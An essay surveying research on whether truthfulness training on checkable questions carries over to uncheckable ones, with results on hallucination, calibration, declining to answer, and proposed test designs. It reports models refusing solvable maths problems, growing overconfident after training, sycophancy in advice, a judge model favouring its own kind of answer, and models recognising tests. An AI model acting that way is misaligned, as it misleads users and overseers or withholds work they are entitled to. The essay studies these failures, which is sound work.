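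Later models haven't kept getting worse. Aigazine reports that, in a later OpenAI system card, 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview. On facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language, the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time. It also rejected 80% of false premises, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. So a company can train a model heavily on checkable tasks without making it bluff more. However, all these tests have known answers, which companies can train against.

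Controlled experiments show the cause more clearly by comparing the same model before and after training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on problems that were unsolvable because a necessary fact was missing or the conditions contradicted each other.

In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that detail, many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, even though its instructions allowed it to reply "I don't know."

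One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other models also declined less often after training. Every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so declining never earned a reward.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in stated confidence. They trained a Qwen model with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science. On these sets, the training mainly made the model more overconfident. Its accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, grew from 0.40 to 0.46. A model with 54% accuracy would have the same error if it claimed to be certain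 of every answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can change the reward instead of hoping for good habits. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one right answer, four wrong ones and three admissions of ignorance:

| | Reward if declining counts as wrong | Relative to average | TruthRL reward | Relative to average |
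|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | +1 | +1.75 | +1 | +1.375 |
| "I don't know" (3) | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Wrong (4) | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |

The usual reward discourages declining and making something up equally. TruthRL's reward encourages declining when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and discourages it when the reverse is true. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5.

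Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested them on three others. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could read retrieved documents:

| Questions | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 43.5% | 19.4% | 48.8% | 56.6% |
| NaturalQuestions | 50.7% | 24.9% | 44.9% | 53.7% |
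| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 14.9% | 44.6% | 52.3% |
| MuSiQue | 73.0% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The improvement was as large on the new questions as on the old kind, as expected if truthfulness transfers broadly. But all four sets consist of short factual questions, so the new questions weren't very different from the old ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, a much smaller drop in relative terms, while accuracy rose slightly. On CRAG, TruthRL's model got fewer questions right than a model trained with a one-point penalty for declining to answer. That model got 60.3% right, 3.7 points more than TruthRL's, but was wrong twice as often.

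Damani and colleagues reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right, p. It then expects p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its most probable answer, so it gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. They call the method RLCR, and they trained one model with it on HotpotQA and another on mathematics:

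| Calibration error | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on five other sets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR's improvement transferred only partly. It removed 94% of the original error on HotpotQA but 48% on the other sets, and 74% on mathematics but 44% elsewhere. An error of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that models may remain confident in several contradictory answers. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, slightly higher outside HotpotQA and slightly lower outside mathematics.

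Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues only asked the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model's error was 0.26 even without that analysis. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model, whose reward also included a Brier term, likewise became better calibrated on general knowledge and science.

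### Learning when to decline

Shi and colleagues had a simpler remedy, which was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward the model for declining those. All the new problems were mathematical, but the effect reached factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?":

| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|
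| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Each cell compares ordinary training with the new mixture. The smallest model hardly learned to decline mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of its training. The new mixture also lowered accuracy on ordinary problems, usually by a few percentage points and at most by ten. Part of this drop may come from flawed training data, because an AI model had altered the problems and about 13% of its alterations had failed in a sample that two of the researchers checked.

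The jump from 1% to 94% looks like very broad transfer, but it doesn't quite establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. All the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question about the world would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell whether the models had also begun to decline factual questions that do have answers.

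A model can carry over the phrase "I don't know" to a new subject without the judgment of when to use it. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with an older method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to any question it always got wrong. On school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the time and answered only 2.4% correctly, although it had solved 83% before training. TruthRL's model declined 2.7% of the same problems. A convincing test of transfer therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions from the same new subject.

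### Research work and judgment

These experiments used small models, and nearly all their questions had short answers. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) covers work closer to the questions people can't easily check. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

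The two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the benchmarks didn't capture most of the difference between them here. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A report can bury its most important finding even if every sentence in it is true. Benchmarks rarely test for these weaknesses because whoever writes a question with an answer key has already decided what is worth asking and which result matters.

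Partial transfer fits these results best. The 82% average is hard to explain if training helps only on checkable claims, since no program could have marked this work, and uniform progress would not easily explain the 17-point gap. The evidence is limited, though, because the tasks came from one organisation and the study compared finished products, which differ in much more than how far their training carried over.

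Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That matters for Anthropic's most relevant test of judgment, because a Claude model was the judge. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a direction that turned out badly. It showed several models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. It favored Claude Opus 4.5 over the human 51% of the time and, a few months later, Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

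Anthropic says this isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because it chose moments when the human had gone wrong. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model faced the same moments. But if the judge favours suggestions like those it would make itself, part of the rise could come from newer models making more suggestions of that kind. Human judges who didn't know the source of each suggestion could settle this at modest cost, since there are only 129 cases.

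### Advice, history and values

There is less evidence on the questions that matter most here. The experiments by Wei, Damani, Shi and their colleagues covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, but not personal advice, disputed history or moral judgment.

The closest test for values is an experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, in which rewarding good arguments made a small model more consistent but didn't improve its moral judgment. That result fits local truth, but the reward came from the model's own preferences rather than from a check on facts, so we can infer little about RLVR from it. For history, the 2026 comparison with Chinese historians measured how well finished models did, not what any particular kind of training had added.

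If truthfulness learned on checkable claims didn't carry over to other claims, we would also expect the high rate of sycophancy that Anthropic found in Claude's relationship advice. But users pushed back most often on that subject, so the same pattern could appear in a model whose honesty carries over fairly well but weakens when users push back.

### How to measure what nobody can mark

Researchers can't directly measure whether a model has become more truthful about uncheckable claims, because they would have to check those claims. No experiment can avoid this problem completely, but several designs come close.

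**Hide answers that somebody knows.** Researchers can treat a checkable subject as if it had no check. They train a model on other subjects, give it no reward on this one, and use the answers only for scoring at the end. For comparison, they train a second copy directly on the hidden answers:

share carried over = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score before training, and the ceiling is the second copy's score. Suppose a model answers 50% of a set of history questions correctly before training, 80% after training on history, and 62% after training only on mathematics. Training on history raised the score by 30 points and training on mathematics raised it by 12, so 40% of the possible gain carried over.

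Anthropic used a scale like this when it asked Claude agents to work out how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models, so doing very well on a hidden-answer test doesn't guarantee that a method will work in the setting the test is meant to represent.

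Another weakness is that questions with known answers tend to have better evidence than questions without them, so a habit that works on the first kind may fail on the second. Researchers could partly allow for this by testing several subjects that are progressively harder to check, such as dates, then the authorship of disputed texts, then the motives that a newly opened archive reveals. If transfer shrinks steadily as checking gets harder, it is probably smaller still on questions with no known answers.

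**One option is to wait for late results.** In Anthropic's 129 research moments, for example, the judge knew how each session had ended. A company could do the same with advice by recording a model's recommendation and stated confidence, then scoring them once the outcome is known. This would test calibration well if the model predicted something definite, such as whether the nurse would still be in the new job after two years, but it would not show whether she should have taken the job.

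The consistency checks used on distant forecasts also work on other questions with a single right answer. Damani and colleagues asked their model each such question repeatedly and added up its confidence in the competing answers, which should total no more than 100%. The total was about 100% on HotpotQA and higher on unfamiliar datasets, though still closer to 100% than the ordinary model's.

Researchers can also test a model with Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds. A model told to answer only above 90% confidence should decline more often than one told to answer above 50%. Researchers can also remove evidence, as Damani and colleagues did when they deleted relevant paragraphs from some HotpotQA questions. A model that is 80% sure why Britain went to war in 1914 after reading the cabinet papers should usually be less sure without them. Failing any of these checks is evidence of a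 problem, but a model can pass them all and still be wrong.

One test is to ask a model questions that are known to be unanswerable, such as whether Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday. The correct response is that nobody knows, so anyone can check the model's answer even though the fact itself can't be checked. Mixing such questions with answerable ones about Caesar would reveal the fault that R-Tuning's model had.

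Any of these tests can mislead if the model has trained on something similar or recognises that it is being tested. Building tests after training reduces the first problem, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states which of its alignment tests the company built then. It also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider such a result alongside the findings on whether the model recognised it was being tested.

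Only the consistency tests apply directly to questions of value, such as whether Britain was right to go to war, because nobody has a hidden answer to check against and no later event will settle the question. Researchers can measure whether a model presents its view as a fact and whether that view changes when the person asking seems to want a different one.
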